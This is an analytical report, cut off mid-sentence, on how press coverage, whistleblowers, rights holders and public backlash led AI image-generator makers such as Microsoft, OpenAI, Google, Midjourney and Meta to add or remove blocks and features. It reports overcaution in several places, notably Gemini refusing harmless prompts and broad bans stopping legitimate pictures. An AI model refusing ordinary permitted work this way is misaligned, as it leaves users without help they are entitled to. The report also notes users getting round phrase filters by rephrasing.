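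Nobody outside Microsoft can separate the effect of CNBC's story from that of the letters to the FTC and the board, which went out the same day. Press coverage can also fail to get a tool fixed. In January, Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft's tool drew Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking or taking drugs. On March 6 its writer could still make an "Elsa-branded pistol", according to the site's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*. The January story came from a specialist site and did not involve a whistleblower.

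The comparison is also unfair to internal reporting in general, because when an employee's warning works, engineers fix the fault and no reporter hears of it. Jones wrote that Copilot Designer did "a pretty good job" of catching blood and widespread gun violence, and somebody at Microsoft or OpenAI presumably did that work without a scandal.

### Pressure to refuse less

Users also push companies to loosen their filters. Under the Tom's Hardware article, one reader wrote "I'm fine with this" about the images of teenagers with assault rifles, and another wondered whether such journalists could survive an episode of *South Park*. People who comment on technology sites aren't typical of the public, but they are often heavy users of these products. Windows Central's writer objected more seriously, asking how a bloody picture of a car crash differs from a film that shows one.

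Ridicule gets a filter removed fastest when the filter seems to protect the company. Around March 1, 2026, Microsoft's Copilot server on Discord blocked the word "Microslop", an insult aimed at its AI products. After the site WindowsLatest reported this, people filled the server with variations on the word and other unwelcome material, and the block disappeared, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt*. This filter applied to chat messages, not images. An image company gives up more when it lifts a block, so it may hold out longer against mockery.

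Competition can also loosen the rules, as it may have done at OpenAI in March 2025, or make them stricter. In his letter to Microsoft's board, Jones praised Google's decision in February 2024 to suspend Gemini's pictures of people, and argued that Microsoft should lead "a competitive race to be the most trustworthy AI company".

The two pressures probably work at different speeds. A shocking picture causes a burst of anger, and the company blocks such images within days. Mistaken refusals annoy many people slightly, but few become news because there is no picture to print. A company that responds mainly to headlines would therefore probably add filters quickly and remove them late, perhaps only when a new model gives it a reason to revise everything at once.

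### What research shows about coverage and company behaviour

Researchers have barely tested whether news coverage causes AI companies to change their products. Several have counted the steps companies reportedly took after something went wrong, but most of these counts cover AI systems in general rather than image generators specifically.

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository built mainly from news reports. They developed categories by hand from 200 incidents, then used a language model to apply them to all 1,060, allowing more than one category per incident. The model's labels matched those of human coders for 87 percent of the actions in a test sample.

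| Reported response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 11.4% |
| Change to the system's design | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 9.0% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 4.4% |

Statements were almost five times as common as design changes. The real gap may be smaller, because statements are public and companies often don't disclose design changes.

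In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a larger collection of 9,705 entries from three incident databases. A language model found some reported response in 6,902 of them. Outright denial made up only about 1 percent of the labels the researchers assigned, though they expect this to be too low because a company that avoids a problem by staying silent rarely gets an article about it. They also used only one article per entry, generally the first one linked, so they could miss a change if, for example, Microsoft blocked a phrase two days after the first story. They did not check whether companies carried out what they announced, or whether it helped.

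These collections can't show the effect of coverage, because nearly every incident in them had some. To measure it, a researcher would need to compare

P(change | coverage) − P(change | no coverage)

and databases made from news reports contain almost no cases for the second term. One could instead report similar failures to several companies, publicise half of them at random, and test the products again later.

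The best evidence that publicity works comes from neighbouring fields. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that injuries fell at US mines after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, and that AI providers reduced gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. The paper also compares 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, and only 1 percent led to a revision that referred to the incident. Without reports from outsiders, investors and the public would hear of few failures.

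Johnson and colleagues looked at 40 campaigns to have a harmful algorithm abandoned, 24 of which had succeeded. They chose well-documented cases, so these figures don't show how often such campaigns succeed in general. Two of the factors they identified were the public's access to the system and the visibility of the criticism. Image generators are easy for the public to access, and criticism of them is highly visible. In Arkansas, by contrast, disabled people lost hours of home care because of an algorithm that no state official could explain. Reporters could not test it themselves and publish the results, as they can with an image generator, and removing it took three years and a court ruling.

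### Whose complaints get through

This route favours famous victims. Swift had millions of fans to raise the alarm and a name that attracts press coverage. A private person whose classmate makes a fake nude of them has neither, yet non-celebrities made up more than half of the targets that Cui and colleagues identified in 41 days of 4chan posts. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found tentative evidence that organisations also received more substantial responses than individual users did. Microsoft, for example, opened an official investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation, but responded with a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to the public in 2016.

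Richards and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media and favours surprising or controversial events. A filter that fails in Turkish may therefore cause harm for longer than one that fails in English before anyone at an American company hears about it. Failures that no English-language outlet covered are also likely to be missing from the data researchers use.

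To get a rule changed, a picture has to shock at a glance, as a cartoon princess with a gun does and a forged receipt doesn't. Stereotypes are harder still to report because they show up only across many pictures. The writer at Tom's Hardware had to enter "Jewish boss" several times, since one picture of a bearded man in a black hat would not have shown a pattern. Almost every result was a stereotyped Orthodox man, often comical or menacing.

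### The case for and against this route

Speed is the main argument for leaving some of this work to journalists and users. Microsoft announced new protections five days after the Swift pictures began to spread, and a legislature would be unlikely to schedule even a hearing that quickly. A company can also reverse a bad block as quickly as it added it, whereas a badly written law may last for years. Companies have changed more than filters after public objections, as when Google paused Gemini's pictures of people and Meta withdrew its Muse Image feature.

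News reports can also start a more formal process. In January 2026, eight US senators wrote to large technology companies about sexualised AI images. The announcement from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (2026) cited reports that Grok was producing about one nonconsensual sexualised image every minute.

However, the company alone decides what to change, and it has the most reason to stop the pictures that reporters already know about. The 2024 phrase blocks were a poor fix technically, but they did block the best-known prompts from CNBC's story. Reporters seldom have time to retest the same prompts months later, so a partial fix can look complete. Detailed coverage may also show other people which products have weak limits.

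Jones wanted Microsoft to handle complaints less haphazardly by tracking each report of a harmful output from the first notice to its resolution, drawing on its long experience with security flaws. He also asked the government to create its own reporting system. Either system would create a record that somebody has to close, even when the complaint comes from an unknown person, but Microsoft would still decide whether "car accident" counted as fixed.

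## How depicted people and rights holders get subjects blocked

Microsoft's phrase blocks of March 2024 were the narrowest kind of response to a bad picture, in which the provider blocks one word, person, character or style without changing the model or its general rules. News reports led Microsoft to add those blocks, but people who appear in pictures and companies that own characters can also ask for a block directly. The result depends on who is asking and how well the software can recognise the subject.

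### How software recognises a subject

Suppose an actress named Jane Marlow asks an image company to stop people making pictures of her.

A list of banned words would miss "Jane Marlo", and if it included "Marlow" alone, it would also block prompts that mention the English town of that name.

Name matching is meant to identify the person a prompt refers to, so it can also cover misspellings, nicknames and descriptions, but its coverage is uneven. Midjourney banned pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in March 2024. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024) reported that a request for the 45th and 46th presidents holding hands also failed, although it named neither man. But according to Gadget Blog's *Midjourney is creating Donald Trump pictures*, people could still get pictures of Trump by asking for the president of the United States.

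To stop edits of an uploaded photo, the company needs face-matching software, which checks whether the face in the photo closely enough matches that of anyone who has objected. The software may miss Marlow in heavy make-up and wrongly block edits to photos of her sister.

Wrong matches become more common as the list grows. If the software confuses two different people with probability *f*, and the list contains *N* faces, the chance that it wrongly blocks a photo of somebody who is not on the list is

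1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

At a hypothetical error rate of one in a million per comparison, and if errors are independent, an opt-out list of 1,000 celebrities' faces would block about one innocent photo in 1,000, while a list of 100,000 ordinary people would block almost one in ten. Face-based opt-out lists therefore work much better for a few famous people than for everyone. Checking for consent is easier, because the software compares the photo only with the person who is supposed to have agreed.

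YouTube deals with wrong matches by having people review them. An adult with a YouTube channel first submits a government photo ID and a selfie video, and verification can take up to five days (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). YouTube then scans each new upload once for that face, but not older videos. The person reviews the matches and can request removal, which YouTube may refuse, for example if the video is a parody. Since August 2026, a claim can also block a video completely, and the uploader can dispute it by saying the person isn't in it. An image generator could not easily copy this procedure because its users expect a picture within about a minute.

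A company can train a classifier on pictures of a fictional character. The classifier could then recognise Elsa from *Frozen* even if the user had asked only for a blonde queen with ice powers. But it might also block a parent who wants to put a photo of a child in an Elsa costume on a party invitation.

A style is harder to block than a character because a style has no clear boundary. The company blocks the artist's name instead, but users can still describe the brushwork.

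### Sora 2 and copyrighted characters

OpenAI released the video model Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for making and sharing clips. The company's guidance at the time covered both images and videos, and most of the disputes that followed could also have arisen over still images.

When Sora launched, a living person had to agree before other users could depict them, but users could depict a copyrighted character unless its owner objected. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, OpenAI did not accept blanket opt-outs, so rights holders had to report specific violations. The article also noted that OpenAI had criticised opt-outs from AI training, saying they presented "significant implementation challenges". Blocking a character in finished videos is probably easier, because OpenAI doesn't have to retrain the model.

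Users soon made a video of SpongeBob SquarePants preparing illegal drugs. MPR News (2025) reported that the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, said infringing videos had "proliferated" on OpenAI's service and on social media. An opt-out that works one violation at a time requires rights holders to find every use of their material. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said they could not feasibly do this.

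OpenAI announced a change on October 3, three days after the launch, according to Piracy Monitor's *OpenAI CEO says Sora 2’s content moderation will improve ‘soon’*. In *Sora update #1*, chief executive Sam Altman promised rights holders "more granular control", similar to the opt-in rule for people. They could decide how users might depict their characters, "including not at all". Cartoon Brew attributed the reversal to criticism from Hollywood and other rights holders, while Altman wrote that many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to set the terms.

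Altman said only that the change would come "soon", and warned that some forbidden characters might still get through. He also planned to share revenue with rights holders who allowed their characters to appear. OpenAI would experiment in Sora and then apply the results "consistently across our products", which would include ChatGPT's image generator.

### The King estate's request

A rule based on consent does not cover the dead unless somebody can consent for them. Sora users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to Michigan Public (2025). Sixteen days after the launch, late on October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was blocking such videos while it "strengthens guardrails for historical figures". King's daughter Bernice King had also objected publicly.

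In the joint statement, OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control". The block covered every depiction of King, so it would also have stopped a pupil from making a respectful re-enactment of a civil rights march with him in it. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* noted that OpenAI's wording implied a temporary pause, though it was unclear whether the company meant to lift it.

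It was also unclear who else could get a likeness blocked. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had not settled who counted as a public or historical figure. TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* reported that, according to a spokeswoman, representatives could make requests for people who were "recently deceased". King had been dead for 57 years, so OpenAI either used "recently" loosely or made an exception for him. Videos of the painter Bob Ross and the singer Michael Jackson remained on the app. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* cited an anonymous Hollywood source who said there was no formal procedure for opting out. Without one, the estate of someone less famous than King might not have known whom to contact.

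### The agreement with actors

Users made videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, even though OpenAI's rule already required his consent. Cranston took his complaint to SAG-AFTRA, and on October 20 he, the union, OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agencies' trade association issued a joint statement. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) contains the full text.

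OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints. The statement includes no deadline, outside test or penalty. The actors therefore got better enforcement of an existing rule and a public promise that OpenAI would find embarrassing to break.

The statement does not explain how the videos of Cranston got through. One possible cause is the conflict between Sora's two launch rules. A character in a live-action series has an actor's face, so a user who asked for the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad* might have received a video of Cranston. The rule on characters would have allowed that request by default, but the rule on people would not have.

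OpenAI and the actors' representatives also endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill to create a federal right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness. Congress had still not passed it by November 21, 2026, when *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (Galindo, 2026) reported a new appeal by the head of one of the agencies. Up to that date, the agreement's main protection was OpenAI's own policy.

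People can also consent to more than they expected. The journalist Katie Notopoulos chose a Sora setting that let anyone make videos of her, and a stranger made one in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's whole profile consisted of similar videos of women, which Notopoulos recognised as fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, doubted that any classifier could prevent this, given how many fetishes there are. Such a video may contain no nudity and look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the rest of the profile. Asking Notopoulos to approve each video before the user could see it would have worked better, but would have made the app slower and less fun.

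### What became of Sora

On March 23, 2026, OpenAI published an overview of Sora's safety measures. The next day it announced that it would discontinue Sora. The app and website closed on April 26, and developer access ended on September 24, according to the schedule in *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power and that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) that the research team would continue simulation work to advance robotics. The company did not cite the disputes over likeness. The product lasted less than seven months after Sora 2 launched, which was too short to show whether the new rules would have held up.

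In December 2025, ten weeks after Sora 2 appeared, Disney agreed to license more than 250 characters to OpenAI for three years, for use in ChatGPT's image generator as well as Sora. VentureBeat cited a report that the companies cancelled the deal when OpenAI closed Sora. Disney's willingness to sign suggests it had objected less to AI pictures of its characters than to having no control over them and receiving no payment.

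### Disney's letter to Google

Disney had complained to Google for months about pictures of its characters before sending a formal demand in December 2025. "We didn't really make any progress," its chief executive, Bob Iger, said, as quoted in eWeek's *Disney Warns Google Over AI Use of Its Characters*. A letter from Disney that September had already forced the chatbot company Character.AI to make changes, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025).

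Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that Gemini still drew Disney characters on December 13 and December 23. By February 2026 it refused, displaying a message about "concerns from third-party content providers" with instructions to edit the prompt and try again, though editing is unlikely to help if the character itself is blocked. Gemini would still draw Shrek, who belongs to another studio, so Google was evidently responding to Disney's complaint rather than applying a general rule against copyrighted characters.

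Android Authority found that Gemini refused both explicit and subtle requests for Disney material. Haughton's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* reports mixed results. Gemini refused Elsa, Bambi, Moana, Spider-Man and Darth Vader, but drew Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck in Disney parks. Copyright law doesn't explain the difference, because although the earliest Mickey Mouse cartoons are out of copyright in the United States, Donald Duck, who first appeared in 1934, is still protected. Google may have blocked characters one by one and missed some of the best known, or it may still have been introducing the change when Haughton ran the tests.

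Blocking a character can also help a studio sell the right to generate it. In September 2026 MediaPost cited a *Los Angeles Times* report that Google could pay a studio about $40 million for the right to generate a single character. A studio can ask for that much only if the generator otherwise blocks the character.

### Midjourney's ban on two candidates

Midjourney blocked pictures of Biden and Trump in 2024 for its own reasons. Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season* reports that the company's founder, David Holz, raised the idea with users in February. The ban took effect in March, according to O'Brien's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (2024).

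Holz presented the block as a temporary measure to make abuse harder during the election. He said that moderation was "kind of hard" and that political speech was not Midjourney's purpose and did not interest him much. The company listed 11 employees on its website and had more than 19 million members on its Discord server, so it could not have judged political pictures one at a time.

Midjourney's ban blocked many harmless pictures. In the week before it, users had made "joe biden eating ice cream" and an abstract photo of Trump in a tiny electric car. When Associated Press journalists tried a second time to make a picture of Trump and Biden on a beach, they set off an "abuse alert". Someone rephrasing an innocent request could have received the same warning. Some users also complained that Midjourney had not properly told them about the change.

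Callum Hood, head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, thought the ban would help fix a major weakness, because Midjourney, more than most tools, had let users make convincing pictures of candidates. But Holz expected determined forgers to switch to tools they could tune to draw a particular person.

### Opt-out or prior consent for four people

The choice between an opt-out and prior consent matters least to a film star, who has agents to watch for misuse. TheWrap reported that some talent agencies sent OpenAI opt-out notices for their clients. Prior consent is still better for the star, because it prevents the first fake and gives the agent something to license. Fans, parodists and some artists lose most from prior consent. On OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 asked the company in *Feature Request* to treat fine art involving public figures differently from realistic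 images. A painted caricature is much less likely to mislead anyone than a fake photo.

If a company requires prior consent to depict a dead public figure, it must decide who speaks for that person and for how long. Michigan Public notes that in California, heirs control a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death. If a similar rule applied to every generator, a teacher would need permission to make a classroom picture of King, and nobody could give permission for someone who died centuries ago. An opt-out avoids these problems but lets users make degrading pictures until the heirs notice. It also doesn't protect a dead person whose family lacks money or contacts.

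A name block does little to protect a local councillor, because an opponent is more likely to upload her photo than to type her name. OpenAI's opt-out form for public figures also offers her little, and she might not qualify for it. A rule requiring her prior consent would forbid a fake photo of her taking a bribe, but it would also let her refuse a cartoon criticising her vote on parking charges. For elected officials, a rule that bans deceptive pictures but allows obvious satire would be better than any of these measures, though it is harder for software to apply than a list of names.

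Private individuals have the greatest need for a rule that requires their consent before an image of them is generated, but the rule helps only if the company checks with the person in the photo instead of taking the user's word. This check would drive some users away.

The time it takes to get a block also varies a great deal:

| Who wanted protection | How they sought it | What they got, and when |
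|---|---|---|
| Hollywood studios | Public criticism of Sora | A promise of more control, 3 days after launch |
| King's estate | A request to OpenAI | A block on videos of King, 16 days after launch |
| Bryan Cranston | His union and agents | Stronger safeguards, announced 20 days after launch |
| Disney | A legal letter to Google | Blocks on many characters within about two months, following months of talks |
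| Any adult with a YouTube channel | Enrolment in face matching | Up to 5 days for verification, then a review of each match |
| Anyone depicted in Sora without consent | A complaint to OpenAI | A promise to respond "expeditiously" |

The Sora times run from the launch, not from the first complaint, so they don't measure how quickly OpenAI answered.

YouTube's table entry also leaves out how long most people waited for access. Rijo's account of the rollout begins with a talent agency partnership in December 2024. Well-known creators began testing the tool in 2025, and a group of politicians, candidates and journalists got access in March 2026. YouTube opened it to all adult creators in May 2026, about 17 months after the partnership began. Celebrities are useful first testers because people often make fakes of them, but a private person may need the tool just as much and has fewer other ways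 to get a video removed.

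## Withdrawing a feature: people in Gemini and Instagram accounts in Muse Image

A company may switch off a whole function of an image generator when a fault can appear in any picture of a certain kind, or when people object to a function that works as intended. Blocking only one character or person would not solve either problem. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people until it could fix a fault. In July 2026, Meta ended a function of its Muse Image generator that put the owners of public Instagram accounts into AI pictures.

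### Pictures of people in Gemini

Google added image generation to the Gemini app at the beginning of February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures with obvious historical errors. The best known showed Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms, which Boorghani's *Google Gemini will let you create AI-generated people again* called "racially diverse Nazis". By February 23, Google had stopped Gemini from drawing people, though it could still draw animals, objects and landscapes.

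Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an apology that day, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want everyone in the pictures to have the same ethnicity.

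Raghavan gave two causes of the failure. The tuning for variety made no allowance for prompts where variety would plainly be wrong, so Gemini drew images it should not have. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts as if they were sensitive.

### How tuning can falsify history

Raghavan did not describe how the tuning worked. One simple method would be to have software add a few words to every prompt about a person before the image model receives it. If a user typed "a German soldier in 1943" and the software added an ethnicity chosen at random, the model might receive "a German soldier in 1943, Black" and draw that. Nothing in this process would check whether the added word fit the year, and the user would see only the resulting image.

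Users would notice such a fault almost immediately. If the added word describes somebody who isn't white half of the time, and the software makes four pictures for each prompt, the chance that at least one of them shows such a soldier is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94 percent

Nobody would need an adversarial prompt to find this. (A few thousand Indian prisoners of war did serve in a German legion, so one such picture isn't impossible. But a set in which half the soldiers are Black or Asian gives a false idea of that army.)

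The same added words would improve many other pictures. If most of the doctors in a model's training pictures are white men, the prompt "a doctor" may produce four white men, and adding a random ethnicity to the prompt would correct this without contradicting the user's request. The tuning therefore needs a condition. Following the pattern that Wang and colleagues tried for content rules, the condition might be to vary the people when the prompt doesn't specify them, unless the setting limits who they could be.

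The researchers had found exceptions hard to write, and this one also requires knowledge of history. Raghavan's examples, "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog", are easy because the prompt names the group. A Viking or a US senator in 1850 is harder, because an accurate image depends on who could have been one. Ancient Rome is harder still, because people from three continents lived in the empire and historians might not agree on the right mixture for one street.

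The growing caution is harder to explain. A finished model doesn't change just because people use it, so Google's engineers must have changed something, such as the training or the filters. Raghavan wrote that Gemini became more cautious "over time", but he didn't say what the engineers had changed or whether they did so before or after the launch. He also wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to draw "any particular group", in reply to complaints that it would not draw white people.

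Gemini's tuning was faulty and it also refused too many prompts, which made a quick repair difficult. Google could have blocked historical prompts, much as Microsoft blocked "pro choice" two weeks later, but that would have added more refusals. If Google had only made Gemini less cautious, it would have generated more images of people with the faulty tuning still in place.

### Bias, haste or a correction that went too far

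Critics who saw political bias argued that Google's staff valued diversity over accuracy, and that the errors consistently removed white people from scenes where they belonged. Raghavan's post partly supports them by confirming that Google deliberately tuned Gemini to depict a range of people, but it doesn't show that anyone at Google wanted historically inaccurate images.

One could have tested whether the errors ran in one direction by asking for samurai and counting the white men. If the tuning was merely crude, white men would have appeared among the samurai about as often as Black men appeared among the German soldiers. But a one-sided result would not have proved a political motive. If a model's training pictures show too many white people, an engineer who only wants to correct the imbalance will add only people of other races.

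The evidence that Google tested too little is stronger. Ordinary users found the fault within three weeks, using simple prompts. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before pictures of people returned, and Google later listed improved tests among its fixes. Google may well have tested the feature before launch but looked for the wrong error. Checking only that the prompt "a doctor" produces a range of people would not reveal that "a German soldier in 1943" does too.

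Google says it was trying to avoid a known problem, and the "Jewish boss" pictures from Microsoft's tool showed that the problem was real. If Google had done nothing, it could have faced the opposite complaint.

But any correction needs a target, and choosing one involves a value judgement. Most nurses are women, for example. A generator that draws only women exaggerates a real majority, one that draws equal numbers of men and women misrepresents the profession, and one that matches the true share will still show a woman to most users who ask for a single nurse. Google's engineers and their critics could have disagreed about which target to choose even if the software had depicted history accurately.

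These explanations are compatible. Google deliberately tuned for diversity, and it very probably tested too little. Its motive is harder to establish from outside because the main evidence is a post by one of its own executives.

### How pictures of people came back

Paying customers were the first to regain the ability to generate images of people, about six months after the pause. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced an "early access version" in English for subscribers to the Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans. In October, Google gave every Gemini user its new image model, Imagen 3 (Android Authority, 2024), but pictures of people still required a subscription. TechRadar's *Google Gemini's new AI image generator just rolled out to everyone* called this an "annoying limitation" and gave the price of Gemini Advanced as $19.99 a month.

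Free users waited about a year. Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, found that the feature worked on only some of the free US English accounts the site checked. Ryan dates this rollout to February 2025. Starting with subscribers gave people a reason to subscribe and gave Google a smaller group to learn from. Google said it would listen to their feedback.

Google said it had made technical improvements, written "clear product principles" and improved its evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses. It did not publish test results from before and after the fix, or say what it had done about the tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* described new guardrails against "overcorrecting for diversity", but Google's announcement doesn't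 mention diversity. Google had also replaced the underlying model with Imagen 3, so if historical pictures improved, outsiders could not tell whether the new model or better tuning was responsible.

The restored version did not support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

The limit on identifiable people did not last. In 2026, Google's *Nano Banana 2.1*, a page about Gemini's current image model, invites users to "make impossible selfies" and to combine two uploaded photos into one picture. In April, Google also began letting Gemini use pictures from a user's Google Photos library, according to Ticong's *New Gemini Update Personalizes AI Images with Nano Banana, Photo Integration* (2026). Android Authority reports that these include pictures of "you and your loved ones". Users have to connect the library first,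 but they don't need their loved ones' consent. Google's help page *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* tells users not to violate other people's privacy rights, which leaves users to judge whether someone would object to being in an image.

Gemini therefore now allows more than the version Google withdrew, which Google had tuned to avoid depicting real people. In December 2025, Google also extended image generation to people under 18 with accounts on Workspace, its software for schools and businesses. They can refine a picture with further prompts but can't edit it directly. One of the two sample prompts in Google's *Users of all ages can now generate images in the Gemini app* (2025) asks for "a public square in ancient Rome", a historical scene with people in it, which is the kind of request Gemini got wrong less than two years earlier.

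### Instagram accounts in Muse Image

Meta launched Muse Image on July 7, 2026. Marketing Edge reprinted the original announcement, including a paragraph that Meta has since deleted from its own page. In that paragraph, Meta told users of the Meta AI app that they could type @ and an Instagram username to generate a picture from that account's public photos. Meta suggested using this for event invitations and mock-ups of joint creative projects.

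The function was on by default for adults' public accounts, and a stranger needed only a username to use it, as the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) explained.

Some of the criticism confused this function with training. The law firm CMS wrote in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that people were concerned about Meta using public posts to train an image generator. But the software was using the photos as references for particular pictures, as the Associated Press story in AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) shows. A company can quickly stop fetching reference photos, but it can't easily remove a photo from a trained model. Ending the function also didn't change Meta's training practices. According to SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new 'gross' AI feature*, Meta's terms still allow it to train AI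 on what people post.

On July 9, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members and all other Instagram users to opt out, and posted instructions for doing so. It said only a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" would be acceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). The talent agency CAA asked Meta to "make protection the default", Tubefilter (2026) reported. Hannah Einbinder, an actor in the series *Hacks*, told Instagram users to turn the function off. The Australian member of parliament Allegra Spender immediately and publicly opted out, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026).

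Sarah Whittle, a social media specialist quoted by SAN, pointed out that public accounts contain photos of children, friends and passers-by as well as their owners. An opt-in for account owners would not have solved this problem, because the other people in the photos would still not have agreed to the function.

On July 10, Alexandr Wang, who heads the Meta division that built Muse Image, told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be". Meta withdrew the function later that day, about 77 hours after launching it. At 3:45 p.m. Pacific time, the company updated its launch announcement to say that the function had "missed the mark", the phrase Raghavan had used about Gemini, and was no longer available.

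SAG-AFTRA welcomed the decision, but it is hard to say how much credit the union deserves. The union had a large audience and gave people something specific to do. However, thousands of ordinary users were also sharing opt-out instructions, and SAN cites a report that the Indian government planned to examine whether the tool complied with the country's strict deepfake rules. When SAN asked whether public pressure had caused the reversal, Clara Fulks, who runs a digital literacy consultancy, pointed to Meta's large presence in India.

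### What Meta removed and what it kept

Meta removed only the link between Instagram usernames and the image generator. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), people can still use the model to edit their photos, combine several into one picture, apply more than 30 effects to Instagram Stories and, in some countries, make pictures in WhatsApp. They can also still @-mention photos they have uploaded themselves (PPC Land, 2026). Meta kept its plans to bring the model to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers.

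The model can still combine "people, objects, clothing, styles, and environments" from several reference photos, according to Meta's technical description. Somebody could therefore screenshot a stranger's public Instagram photo, upload it to Meta AI and ask for much the same picture as before. Neither of Meta's two announcements describes a check that the person in an uploaded photo has consented.

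The extra step won't stop a determined harasser, but it may stop many casual users, who wouldn't have thought of putting a stranger into a picture if the app hadn't suggested it. Meta also no longer supplies the stranger's photos.

Fulks told SAN that Meta had not removed the pictures people had already made, while CMS described their fate as uncertain at the end of July. According to PPC Land, Meta did not disclose how many pictures there were or how many accounts they drew on.

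Fulks also said that "remixing" other people's posts was still possible and on by default. This seems to contradict Meta's notice, unless Fulks meant a function other than tagging. Meta did not reply to SAN's request for comment, so Fulks is the only source for the claim.

### Why a better filter would not have helped

Before the reversal, Meta defended Muse Image, telling Axios that the tool had protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people". Even if those protections had worked perfectly, a stranger could have put an Instagram user into a pleasant picture of a garden party without asking. The picture would have complied with Meta's content rules, but the person shown could still have objected to being in it. Public Citizen, the consumer group that had called the function an invasion of privacy, wanted companies to get "affirmative consent" before using anyone's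 likeness, whatever the picture showed.

Meta could have kept the function and turned it off by default. But few people change a setting, and a group picture works only if everyone in it has done so. If a share *q* of accounts had opted in and a user wanted *k* friends in an invitation, the chance that all of them were available would be

qᵏ

If one account in ten opted in, a request for a picture with two friends would succeed 1 percent of the time. The real figure would be somewhat higher because friends tend to make similar choices. Meta may have dropped the function instead of changing the default because most attempts would end in an error message, though it has not said so. OpenAI required consent before Sora users could depict a living person, but Sora's users had more reason to agree because appearing in friends' videos was one of the app's main attractions.

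Instagram could also have sent the friend each finished picture to approve before the user could download it. This would have been slower, and a hostile user could have sent someone insulting pictures as approval requests. But it would have allowed the party invitation that Meta had in mind, and the friend would at least have known the picture existed.

### Pausing, repairing or removing

How a company withdraws something depends partly on whether it can separate the fault from the rest of the product. Gemini's tuning could affect any picture of a person, so Google could not list the bad prompts in advance. But software can usually tell whether a prompt asks for a person, so Google could turn off images of people and leave the rest of the generator running. Meta's task was easier because tagging Instagram accounts was a separate function. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot Designer was adding violent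 or sexual details to harmless prompts. These details could appear in almost any picture, so Microsoft had no similar category to turn off, and Shane Jones, the engineer who reported the problem, asked it to withdraw the whole product.

How much the product depends on the feature also matters. A generator that can't draw people is of little use for a birthday card or an advertisement, so Google had good reason to fix the feature. Tagging took up one paragraph of Meta's announcement and had existed for only three days when Meta withdrew it. Meta also had a larger business to protect, since it planned to offer Muse Image to advertisers within weeks. Advertisers already had reason to distrust Meta's default settings. In June, PPC Land recounts, the outdoor retailer REI discovered that Meta had enrolled it in a different AI image tool without its knowledge. An ad with a visibly deformed bicycle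 had run on Instagram for about a week.

The two decisions differed even more in how they affected honest users. During Gemini's pause, a teacher who wanted a picture of a Roman market for a worksheet had to use another company's generator. After Meta's decision, someone making a party invitation can ask a friend for a photo, as the objectors wanted, and upload it.

Suppose a faulty feature does harm *h* each day and gives honest users a benefit *b*, and a repair will take *T* days. Switching the feature off during the repair is better than leaving it on if

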